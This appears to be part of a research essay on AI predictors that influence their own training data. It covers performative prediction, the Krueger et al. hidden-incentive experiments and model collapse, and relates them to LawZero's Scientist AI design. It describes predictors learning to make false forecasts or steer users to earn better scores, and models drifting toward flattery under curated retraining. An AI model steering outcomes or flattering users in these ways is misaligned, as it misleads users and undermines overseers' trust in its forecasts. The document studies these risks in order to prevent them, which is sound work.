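An abrupt reaction violates the condition. Suppose nurses visit a certain kind of patient whenever the forecast chance of recovery is below 50%. These patients recover 90% of the time with a visit and 20% without one. If the model forecasts 20%, the nurses visit and 90% of the patients recover, so the next version forecasts 90%. The nurses then stop visiting, recoveries fall to 20%, and the cycle repeats. Forecasting the recovery rates both with and without a visit, as in the intensive care example, would end the cycle.

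The condition is also hard to apply directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead defines the distribution map in terms of a network's predictions, so two networks with different weights but identical predictions lead to the same data.

### When the stable point scores worst

A stable model can have a high performative risk. Miller and colleagues prove that, under an additional condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex (bowl-shaped) if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. Between the two limits, retraining still converges, but in some problems it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

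The newspaper is such a problem. Its sensitivity of 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 1, and the honest forecast of 50% has the highest expected squared error. If readers reacted less strongly, so that the chance of a run was 0.3 + 0.4q, the honest forecast would have the lowest expected error, at 0.25 compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

However, an honest forecast isn't generally optimal, even when the outcome reacts only weakly to it. If the chance of a run were 0.18 + 0.4q, where q is the forecast, the stable forecast would be 30%, with an expected error of 0.21, but a forecast of 0% would have an expected error of only 0.18. An earlier theorem by Perdomo and colleagues limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be. In the original newspaper example, the limit is 60 percentage points, and the actual gap under squared error is 50.

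Miller and colleagues see this as a reason to stop aiming for stability. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas hold up elsewhere. They propose instead that engineers first estimate how the data respond to different models, then pick the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. They note that this resembles model-based planning in reinforcement learning.

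This makes sense for a bank that wants few surprises from its loans. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that people use the loss in performative prediction to encourage favorable outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. But a predictor built to describe the world would become less truthful. The two-stage method would also break LawZero's rule, because it selects a predictor based on the predicted effects of its answers.

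### Trials whose users confirm the forecasts

Engineers usually try a new model on a small group before releasing it widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much engineers can learn from such a trial if the test group, the wider population or both react to the model. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests route forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area.

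In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, the test group makes the forecasts come true and the wider population then makes them false. A model can therefore look accurate in a trial because it influenced the participants. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, assuming that people's reactions change gradually as the model changes. The limits depend on the sample size and on the share of people in the sample who reacted, such as the drivers who changed their route, and the company can observe both.

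Rodemann and colleagues applied their results to German labor-market records from 1975 to 2017, which contain more than 60 million rows. In the example, a job center predicts which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and sends those at high risk to training programs. The guarantee weakens as the center sends more people to training based on the predictions, so changing a population makes it harder to learn about. They also found that retraining on the altered sample can improve the guarantee.

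### Krueger's experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) report the clearest experiments on selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied programs that can improve their scores by changing their own future data. They call an incentive hidden if a program would gain from some behavior but its training method doesn't lead it to learn that behavior. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the loss stays the same.

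In one test, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected squared error on the current step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of the true average adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict.

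Programs trained only by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the false prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, even though the loss was the same and each copy still learned by ordinary gradient descent between rounds of selection.

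Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent trained to maximize only its current reward should therefore always defect, and without selection it did. With population-based training, which adds selection, agents often cooperated, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

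Selection had this effect even when it was based on only one step at a time. To explain how, Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns half a point, so the algorithm copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy also earns half a point, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector loses half a point because it defected on the previous step. The algorithm replaces it with the copy, and the three cooperators survive.

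A program can also learn this behavior without any selection among copies. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, on the same game. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. Because it usually repeated its last move, its estimate for cooperating included rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. This mistake resembles estimating the effect of an announcement from records in which only the sickest patients received one. Without a specially chosen starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

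Another experiment simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Selecting among 20 copies of the network by accuracy made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

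Below 60% accuracy, the selected programs changed their users less than ordinary programs did. They changed users more only when they were more accurate, so tests on weak predictors could miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues describe the simulation as extremely crude, and they built in the effect of articles on users, so it can show how selection uses that effect but not how large the effect is on a real news site.

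Their remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. A program that makes the next step easier then helps whichever program arrives next, which removes its advantage in the ranking. This nearly eliminated the behavior in both tests, although ten programs with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation because the copies of the site grew different from one another, so a program that did well on one might not suit the next.

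Population-based training selected for predictors with lower performative risk, which Miller and colleagues proposed minimizing on purpose a year later. Hudson's 2025 experiments produced similar steering without selection. Hudson's zero-sum score resembles context swapping, since a predictor gains nothing from making the task easier if its competitors benefit equally.

### How deployed predictors change later records

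Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that performativity, a model's influence on the data it predicts, often appears in machine learning as distribution shift, meaning that new data no longer resemble the training data. Engineers who see such a shift may retrain without realizing that their own model caused it.

Researchers have measured several parts of this loop. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 Facebook study which found that the news feed algorithm affected the similarity of the posts people saw almost as much as their choice of friends did. They also cite a 2014 study which found that the range of items a recommender system suggested narrowed over time, and a 2019 study which found that seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it. These studies support the assumptions behind the news simulation, but they don't measure how much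 selection among versions adds to the effect.

In data studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients because, as Krueger and colleagues explain, hospitals had already treated them more aggressively. If doctors had given these patients less care because of the low forecast, they would have removed the cause of the good results. In this case the doctors' own judgment produced the pattern, but a successful warning system would produce the same pattern in the data used to train its successor. For example, some US school districts forecast which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, a model retrained on the results may stop flagging the students who need it.

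A predictor can also affect which records exist. Fybish and Susnjak describe lenders whose later data include only the loans that their model approved. Suppose a bank has five records from a group of borrowers, three of whom repaid. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of repayment is 4/7, or 57%. If the bank lends only when this estimate is above 80%, it will never collect another record from the group, even if the true rate is 90%. Retraining will leave the forecast at 57%, although nobody selected that forecast for its effects.

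To correct the estimate, someone has to lend to a few borrowers whom the model would reject. A posterior can show how uncertain the 57% is, but the training LawZero proposes would not reward a predictor for seeking the missing records. People or outer code would have to decide whether the information is worth the risk.

### Later outcomes in the next Scientist AI dataset

Bengio and colleagues allow training to use outcomes from deployment only in a later run. During a run, the dataset stays fixed, and engineers may choose among saved versions of the predictor only by measurements derived from that dataset. Once people observe what happened after a forecast was released, they may include that outcome and its context as an ordinary record in a larger dataset for a new run.

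A predictor gains nothing in its current run by causing convenient data to appear later. In the next run, the target is the posterior given the larger dataset, regardless of which version of the predictor caused the new events. Those events have already happened by then, so the proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant applies again.

Such a predictor should also learn more from the records than simple retraining does. Suppose the newspaper's records show that runs followed 74% of its 90% forecasts and 64.4% of its 74% forecasts. If the predictor correctly models the chance of a run as a linear function of the published forecast q, it can recover that function, 0.2 + 0.6q, from these two results. The outer code can then find the fixed point at 50% without first printing a series of wrong forecasts. This requires each record to include the forecast that readers saw.

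### When developers keep what works

Selection across training runs can make predictors depend on their consequences even if every run excludes that signal. Suppose a company trains ten predictors each year, using different priors, data mixtures and network sizes. It releases each one to a different group of customers, then bases the next year's ten on the recipe used for the group that renews its subscriptions most often. Although no loss function includes renewals, over the years the company selects recipes for their effects on customers.

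Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors, but their Requirement 3.36 covers only what happens within a training process. They also assume, separately, that the prior and dataset are neutral. A company that picks its priors by their commercial results would violate that assumption. Bengio and colleagues think slanted data are very unlikely to arise by accident, but repeated selection can produce such data without anyone intending it.

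Choosing the best of K predictors can raise the probability of any trait by at most a factor of K, because at least one of the K must already have had it. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, choosing among 100 runs leaves a chance of at most one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that every run stays within the one-in-a-million limit, even if developers change the recipe after earlier runs.

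If the winner's weights become the starting point for the next round, the factors can multiply. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten could in principle make a trait up to ten billion times as likely. Krueger and colleagues mention copying weights as one reason that population-based training affects what programs learn so strongly. Bengio and colleagues assume an unstructured random starting point in their safety argument. A run that began from weights the market had already selected would not meet that assumption.

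Fresh random weights therefore protect considerably against a rare and complicated harmful plan, but much less against a small bias, because small biases are common. In the newspaper example, a version that prints 40% instead of 50% lowers its expected squared error from 0.250 to 0.248. Engineers would need about 10,000 forecasts from that version before the advantage reached twice its standard error. Bank runs are too rare for that, but a large website could collect that many outcomes quickly and then repeat the comparison.

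Better training reduces the effect of selecting predictors by later outcomes. The posterior is the only minimum of LawZero's objective, so predictors trained well on the same prior and data should give nearly the same answers. The remaining choices are the prior, the data, how engineers label sources and the settings of the outer code.

### Ordinary practices that reward influence

Several common practices use outcomes in this way. The table describes how each could favor an influential predictor and what developers could do instead.

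| Practice | How influence can win | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a saved version by its error in live use | Each version's forecasts help to cause the events that determine its error | Score all versions on the same fixed records |
| A/B tests, which give different versions to different users | Developers keep the version whose users behaved more predictably or profitably | Add the results to the next dataset, and choose the version by fixed tests |
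| User ratings | Pleasing or persuasive answers receive higher ratings | Record each rating as something a user said, not as a reward |
| Commercial survival | Companies with more influential predictors keep more customers and train more successors | Judge competing predictors on the same events |

Bengio and colleagues allow choices in the outer code to be based on measurements on fixed data, static tests and explicit estimates of harm. The alternatives for ratings and A/B tests follow from their rules on recording data.

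Selecting predictors with fixed tests can still depend indirectly on the consequences of deployment. Suppose a company has two test suites that favor different predictors, and its managers come to trust the suite that picked past commercial successes. Market results then influence every later choice, even though each choice uses a fixed test. An audit would have to cover how the company picks its tests as well as how predictors perform on them.

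Commercial survival is the hardest form of selection to control because no single developer does the selecting. If newspapers cover different banks and readers subscribe to the one with the best record, a newspaper that prints 16.5% will tend to beat one that honestly prints 50%. Judging all newspapers on the same banks would largely remove this advantage, since a rival could forecast the resulting events more accurately. But customers rarely compare AI systems on the same events, and they may care more about whether an answer pleases them than whether it is true.

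Developers also can't ignore consequences altogether. If a predictor's answers injure people, its owner should withdraw it. But withdrawal is a form of selection by outcomes, and it works only on harms that somebody notices. If one version gives obviously dangerous medical advice and another subtly discourages patients from seeking care, the company will probably remove the first version sooner, and the second may survive many rounds of review. LawZero's approach would add the reports of injury to the next dataset and put any stricter limit on releasing answers in the outer code.

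## What happens when a predictor is trained on its own outputs?

A predictor trained on its own outputs becomes more certain without learning anything about the world. If someone chooses which of those outputs go into the training data, ordinary likelihood training also moves the predictor toward that person's preferences. Neither problem arises when the right answers come from another source, such as a fixed simulator, even if the predictor wrote the questions.

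### Imaginary patients

The clinic's ten records give a posterior chance of recovery of 8/12. Suppose the predictor invents an eleventh outcome by drawing at random with that probability, and the draw comes out as "recovered". A real recovery has probability θ, so it favors high recovery rates. The invented recovery has probability 8/12 whatever θ is, because the predictor drew it from its own forecast. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the weight on every rate by the same number, which cancels in the rescaling, and the posterior stays where it was. (A real patient's recovery is still evidence, even if a released forecast helped to cause it.)

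Suppose engineers now add the invented outcome to the records as though it came from a real patient. The forecast rises to 9/13, or 69.2%, after an invented recovery and falls to 8/13, or 61.5%, after an invented failure. The predictor then draws another outcome from the new forecast, and the cycle repeats. This process is called a Pólya urn. The urn starts with 8 white balls and 4 black ones, and each time someone draws a ball, they put it back along with another of the same color.

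The average forecast never moves, because

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12

But each run of the process settles on its own value. One may end near 55% and another near 80%. Across many runs, the final values follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which is also the posterior for θ after the ten real records. Each run in effect draws one recovery rate at random from that posterior, and the predictor's distribution for θ narrows to that rate.

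The original posterior had 95% of its weight between 39% and 89%. If the predictor still forecasts about 67% after 1,000 invented patients, 95% of its posterior weight will be within three percentage points of that forecast, even though the clinic still has only ten real records. With random draws, the expected squared error of its estimate, averaged over the original posterior, approaches twice its original value. Adding 8/12 of a recovery and 4/12 of a failure each time, instead of a random draw, would keep the forecast at 67%, but the false certainty would grow just as fast.

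### Treating an output as an intervention

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) trace such errors to a confusion between actions and observations. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every opened box in the records contains the prize.

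The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and it correctly picks each with probability 1/2. But if it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it concludes that the prize must be in the chosen box and predicts success with certainty, when the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, written do(·). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterward, the two ways of updating are

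P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) accounts for the evidence an expert's action would give about the hidden fact θ. When the model chooses an action without knowing that fact, the action gives no evidence about it, so the second formula omits the factor. The model can still learn from what happens after it acts.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, to a third of their previous value. But if the model also treats its own pull as evidence of what the expert would do, it multiplies those odds by six,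 so losing on arm 3 doubles them. In the three printed runs with this error, one imitator got stuck on a bad arm from the third pull, one mostly repeated another bad arm, and one found the best arm. When the imitators treated their pulls as interventions, all three had largely settled on the best arm by the last five of 20 pulls.

A language model has the same problem because it receives its own words and the user's as the same kind of token. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, is told that the menu is tacos, and later goes back to cheeseburgers, partly because it treats its own earlier sentence as evidence. They warn that if a model's text enters a web corpus and the model is later trained on it, the training will confirm the model's existing biases.

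The remedy requires knowing which data the model produced and what information it had at the time. If an expert is available during training, the model can act and have its predictions scored against what the expert would have done, with a stop-gradient on the model's own actions. This resembles DAgger but addresses a different error that remains even if the model can represent the expert perfectly. Learning to act this way from recorded demonstrations alone was still an open problem in 2021. The error is small when the observations already reveal the hidden fact.

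LawZero's proposal uses the same idea. Bengio and colleagues require that setting a released forecast with do(·) change only the predictor's beliefs about the future, not the past. If the system's own answers appear in a later dataset, labels should identify them as statements by that system. A posterior conditioned on a statement's source will then give it no weight as new evidence about patients.

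Labels are harder to supply for text from the open web, because synthetic content there is now indistinguishable from real data, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). Another model's outputs can also be informative. If a predictor at a second clinic learned from 100 other patients, its samples would provide some information about those patients. But however many samples it produced, they could never be more informative than the 100 records it learned from.

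### Model collapse

The urn adds invented records to real ones, but the effect is more severe when invented records replace the real ones. Suppose a program uses the share of recoveries in its records, initially 7/10, as its forecast, draws ten new patients from that forecast, replaces the old records with the new ones and repeats. Once all ten invented patients have the same outcome, the program never generates the other outcome again. This happens after about a dozen rounds on average. The program ends up forecasting recovery with probability 1 in 70% of runs and probability 0 in the rest.

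Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes "irreversible defects" in later models. Rare content disappears first. If a model learns the word frequencies of a large corpus exactly and generates a new corpus of the same size, a word that appeared once in the original has about a 37% chance of being missing from the new one. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that the time until repeated training forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. When a bell curve is refitted each round to n of its own samples, its spread shrinks to zero after roughly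 n rounds.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old data after each round of training with keeping it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated a dataset as large as the original, and they trained a freshly initialized model on either that dataset alone or the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. Test loss rose with each round when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

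The larger dataset explained only part of the benefit. When the researchers let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size but left out the real stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. A model of molecular shapes, trained first on 40,000 examples, also kept a roughly constant loss over eight rounds with accumulated data. For an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose and the model stopped generating details such as glasses.

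They explain the difference with a chain of linear models, each fitted to the previous one's outputs. When each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows linearly. When the data accumulates, the error added in round i shrinks like 1/i². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times the first round's. The Pólya urn also accumulates data and has bounded error, but it still becomes falsely certain. Average test loss would barely reveal this. If the true recovery rate were 67% and a run settled on 60%, the log loss would rise by only about 0.01.

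Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the picture more precise without changing it much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if synthetic samples fully replace the data for T rounds, the expected distance from the original bell-shaped distribution is at least

1 − exp(−T² d ÷ (128π n))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the smallest sample size. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, it is at least 0.22 after 100 rounds and 0.89 after 300. The same work finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively.

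*Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a theorem that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. These results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded and still stop falling. Suppose the true recovery rate is 65%, but a tenth of all records come from a program that always reports recovery. As records accumulate, the estimate will approach 68.5% instead of 65%. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as doing much worse than the model would have with the same amount of natural data.

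The practical advice to keep real data in the training corpus is fairly settled. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives retaining real human data as the standard remedy. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) is stricter, counting any change in a model's predictions from training on its own samples as forgetting. This agrees with the Bayesian calculation, in which an invented patient should leave the posterior unchanged.

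Many developers do want the model to change, however. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) aims for each model to improve on its predecessor, and tests for lost skills one by one on school mathematics problems. A model's unfiltered samples cannot supply new information for this, so the improvement has to come from whatever checks, corrects or selects them.

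### Keeping the preferred of two samples

Suppose a language model praises one business plan in ten and criticizes the rest. It writes two responses to each plan, and users keep one, choosing a response with praise if there is one. Engineers then train the next model to imitate the kept responses. If the share of praise is p, both responses are critical with probability (1 − p)², so the next model's share is 1 − (1 − p)². The table compares this process with two milder versions.

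| Round | Users always keep praise | Users keep praise in 73% of mixed pairs | Users always keep praise, but half of each dataset is original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 14% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 57% | 27% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 36% | 24% |
| 5 | 97% | 47% | 26% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 32% |

The model is trained by plain imitation with log loss, and the engineers never specify a reward, yet it comes to maximize what its users prefer. With selection, the share of praise always moves in the same direction instead of drifting randomly.

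Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove this in general. In their model, users see K samples and keep sample x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r measures how much they like it. (The 73% in the table is e/(1 + e), the result for two samples whose rewards differ by 1.) The next model learns the distribution of kept samples. For very large K, one round gives

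new probability of x = old probability × exp(r(x)) ÷ average of exp(r)

After t rounds, the exponent is t × r(x). The resulting distribution is exactly the best policy for reward maximization with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so each further round of imitation weakens the penalty. If the predictor starts at 20% praise, as in the earlier business-plan example, it would reach 65% after two rounds and 99.98% after ten.

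For any K of at least 2, the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) ÷ highest exp(r)

The model therefore always improves as long as people like some of its samples more than others. If the first model gives the best-liked outputs some probability, the process converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as the first model.

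Mixing in original data, the usual remedy for collapse, works much less well against selection because it limits the shift but does not reverse it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every round mixes original data with curated samples, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level. In the table, with half the data original, praise settles at 32%, about three times its original share. If only a tenth were original, it would settle at 90%.

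Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show the same pattern. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that repeated curation made a model generate more and more airplanes, the class the simulated users liked best. The researchers then let an adversary tamper with the curation. Adding real photographs pulled the model back toward the real distribution, but a limited number was not enough to defend against the adversary.

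Such selection already happens without anyone planning it. Ferbach and colleagues describe the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favorite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' preferences as well as from the generator.

### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

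Developers also filter on purpose. They let a model attempt many problems, discard the failures and fine-tune it on the rest. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summed up the connection in the title of their article, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. Let R(y) be 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient

Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y)

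where π is the current model. Imitating the kept answers follows

Σ μ(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y)

where μ is the model that wrote them. At the start of each round the two models are the same, so the two gradients are equal. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes several well-known methods for improving reasoning, including STaR and ReST, as following this pattern.

The gradients separate as training continues, because the answers still come from the old model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe imitation of filtered data as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. The bound follows from the fact that any positive number x is at least 1 + ln x. Applying this to the ratio π(y)/μ(y) gives

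Σ π(y) R(y) ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) × [1 + ln(π(y)/μ(y))]

and the only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the log likelihood of the kept answers. The two sides are equal when π = μ, but the bound becomes loose as the model improves. If a model starts with a 10% success rate and reaches 100%, the right-hand side is only 0.33. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound. Their version was competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms and scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest.

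*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a system that trains computer-operating agents with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Each round of fine-tuning uses all the verified successes so far and starts from the same base model to avoid drift. The final reinforcement learning stage bases rewards on automatic checks of whether the agent completed each task. Restarting from the base model removes changes that have built up in the weights, but the training data still reflects the choice of which attempts to keep. Similarly, a predictor trained from fresh random weights on text that earlier users had selected would still be influenced by their choices.

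### When the answers come from somewhere else

Filtering a program's samples can also be valid inference. Suppose a program draws a recovery rate at random from the uniform prior, simulates ten patients at that rate, and keeps the rate only if exactly seven recover. It keeps about one draw in eleven. The kept rates follow the correct posterior, with an average of 8/12, so a network trained on them would give the right forecast. This filter selects simulations that match what happened, whereas the users who kept praise were selecting responses they liked.

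Training on simulated data is similarly safe if the simulator stays fixed. Suppose the program draws recovery rates from the posterior and simulates pairs of future patients. A network can learn from these pairs how likely the second patient is to recover if the first one does. The correct probability is 9/13, the same number the urn reached after one invented recovery. Using 9/13 as the forecast for the next patient would be a mistake, because the first recovery is only hypothetical. A million simulated pairs would make the network better at answering such conditional questions, but the forecast for the next patient would still be 8/12.

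*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of Scientist AI, proposed two networks. The world model would generate theories that explain the data, and the inference machine would learn to answer questions, largely by training on simulations of those theories. The paper compares this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large neural network. The rules stay the same however many games a program plays against itself. The comparison applies only to where the training data comes from, because a Go program also learns to win, and the inference machine should have no such goal.

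A fixed simulator can still be wrong. If it uses a recovery rate of 80% when the true rate is different, the network will learn 80%. But the error comes from the simulator and does not grow with each round of training.

A predictor may also generate its own questions if something else determines the answers. For example, it could generate multiplication problems for a calculator to solve, and its choice of problems would not change the correct products. On-policy distillation likewise takes its answers from a fixed teacher.

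The remaining danger is that the predictor's own samples never include the cases it gets wrong. Suppose theories A and B deserve equal weight, but a GFlowNet proposes only A. Some GFlowNet losses compare the probability of each proposal with its score divided by a learned total. The network can bring such a loss to zero on its own samples by setting the total equal to A's score and giving A a probability of 1. Those samples would not reveal that B was missing. The 2025 paper acknowledges that networks can miss good theories and suggests supplying all existing human scientific theories as candidates. This guarantees that training considers those theories, but not ones nobody has proposed.

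### Scientist AI's sampled explanations

The current design also learns partly from statements it generates itself. A network called the Explainer proposes statements that might help answer a question. The predictor samples whether each one is true, then answers the question given those truth values. The final answer is the average over several samples. In training, this lets the predictor learn about facts that no record states directly.

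Suppose the Explainer samples the explanation "this patient has an infection". The predictor assigns this a probability of 50%, and assigns recovery a probability of 44% with an infection and 90% without one, so its overall probability of recovery is 67%. If the records show that the patient recovered, that outcome should lower the probability of infection to 0.5 × 0.44/0.67, or 33%. If no outcome is on record, the sampled explanation should not change the predictor's probabilities. Counting it as a diagnosed infection would make the predictor more likely to sample infection again without any new evidence, as in a Pólya urn.

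Bengio and colleagues ban training signals from the effects of released answers, but these samples never leave the system, so the ban does not settle whether the predictor may train on them. Two other requirements are more relevant. The dataset must stay fixed, so engineers may not add sampled guesses to it, and the posterior must be the only minimum of the training objective. Training that treated invented infections as observations would generally move the predictor away from the posterior. An actual algorithm would still have to meet both requirements.

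The choice of explanations could introduce selection. The Explainer selects which statements to consider, and the predictor assigns each a probability of being true. If those probabilities are consistent, the choice of statements doesn't bias the forecast. The average forecast is 67% whether the Explainer selects a statement about an infection, one about the patient's age or none at all, provided that the true and false cases are weighted by their probabilities.

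A filter on the sampled answers would break this. Suppose the system draws two samples and keeps whichever gives the more confident forecast. It would keep "no infection" 75% of the time, and the forecast would rise to 78.5%. If engineers trained the predictor on the kept samples and repeated the process, the forecast would reach 87% and the probability of infection would fall to 6%. The predictor would underestimate the danger of an infection even though nobody had rewarded optimism about patients, and the code that checks answers for harm relies on its estimates.

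The 2025 paper suggested training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of a particular prediction. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof, which makes a claim more certain by showing that it follows from the axioms. For uncertain facts, the system would have to weight each explanation by its probability instead of by how confident it makes the answer.

The 2025 paper also describes a loop between the two networks. Calculating exactly how well a theory explains the data often takes too much computation, so the inference machine may estimate it. The inference machine is trained on simulations of the favored theories, and its estimates then influence which theories are favored. According to the paper, this loop should penalize theories that are hard to compute with. The paper describes this as partly an advantage, since chemists also use approximations where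 exact quantum physics would be impractical.

But the simulator in this loop is no longer fixed. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the inference machine underestimates the fit of the harder one by a factor of two. That theory would get a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so it would be simulated less often. With less training on it, the inference machine might underestimate its fit even more in the next round. Engineers could look for this by guaranteeing neglected theories a share of the simulations and occasionally calculating their fit to the real data with a slower, more exact method.

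## Is independence from consequences what makes a predictor non-agentic?

Independence from consequences does not by itself make a predictor non-agentic. A training target that does not depend on consequences removes one reason for a predictor to steer events, but some systems with such a target are still agentic, and other systems are non-agentic without one. The answer also depends on what counts as an agent and on whether training can produce goals that it never rewards.

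### Would the system behave differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it tries to go right, and 30% if it tries to go left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

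Whether a system counts as an agent under this definition depends on where we draw its boundary. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a program that learned by trial and error in clinic A keeps outputting "high risk" after engineers freeze it and move it to clinic B, so the training process was an agent but the frozen program is not.

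Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a finished predictor is non-agentic, because a frozen network can pass even if training selected all its answers for their effects. Kenton and colleagues conclude that finding goal-directed behavior often requires examining the process that created the system. Some frozen systems also adapt without retraining. For example, a language model may stop announcing in clinic B if it is told in its prompt that nurse visits spread infection there.

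The definition also covers some systems whose only goal is accuracy. In another example from the paper, a "critic" forecasts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses the forecasts to choose actions. The critic's forecasts change when the effects of the actions change, so the critic counts as an agent whose goal is accuracy. A forecaster would also count as an agent if engineers retrained it in each clinic. A narrower concept is needed to distinguish systems that track the world from systems that steer it toward particular outcomes.

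### Paths from an output to a score

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask whether a system could gain by controlling a variable, X. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected score would change if X alone were changed to the value it would have had after some other output.

In clinic A, the best policy announces "high risk" and earns 0.80 points per patient. If the nurses behaved as though they had not heard the announcement, the policy would earn 0.65. The program therefore has a control incentive on nurse visits.

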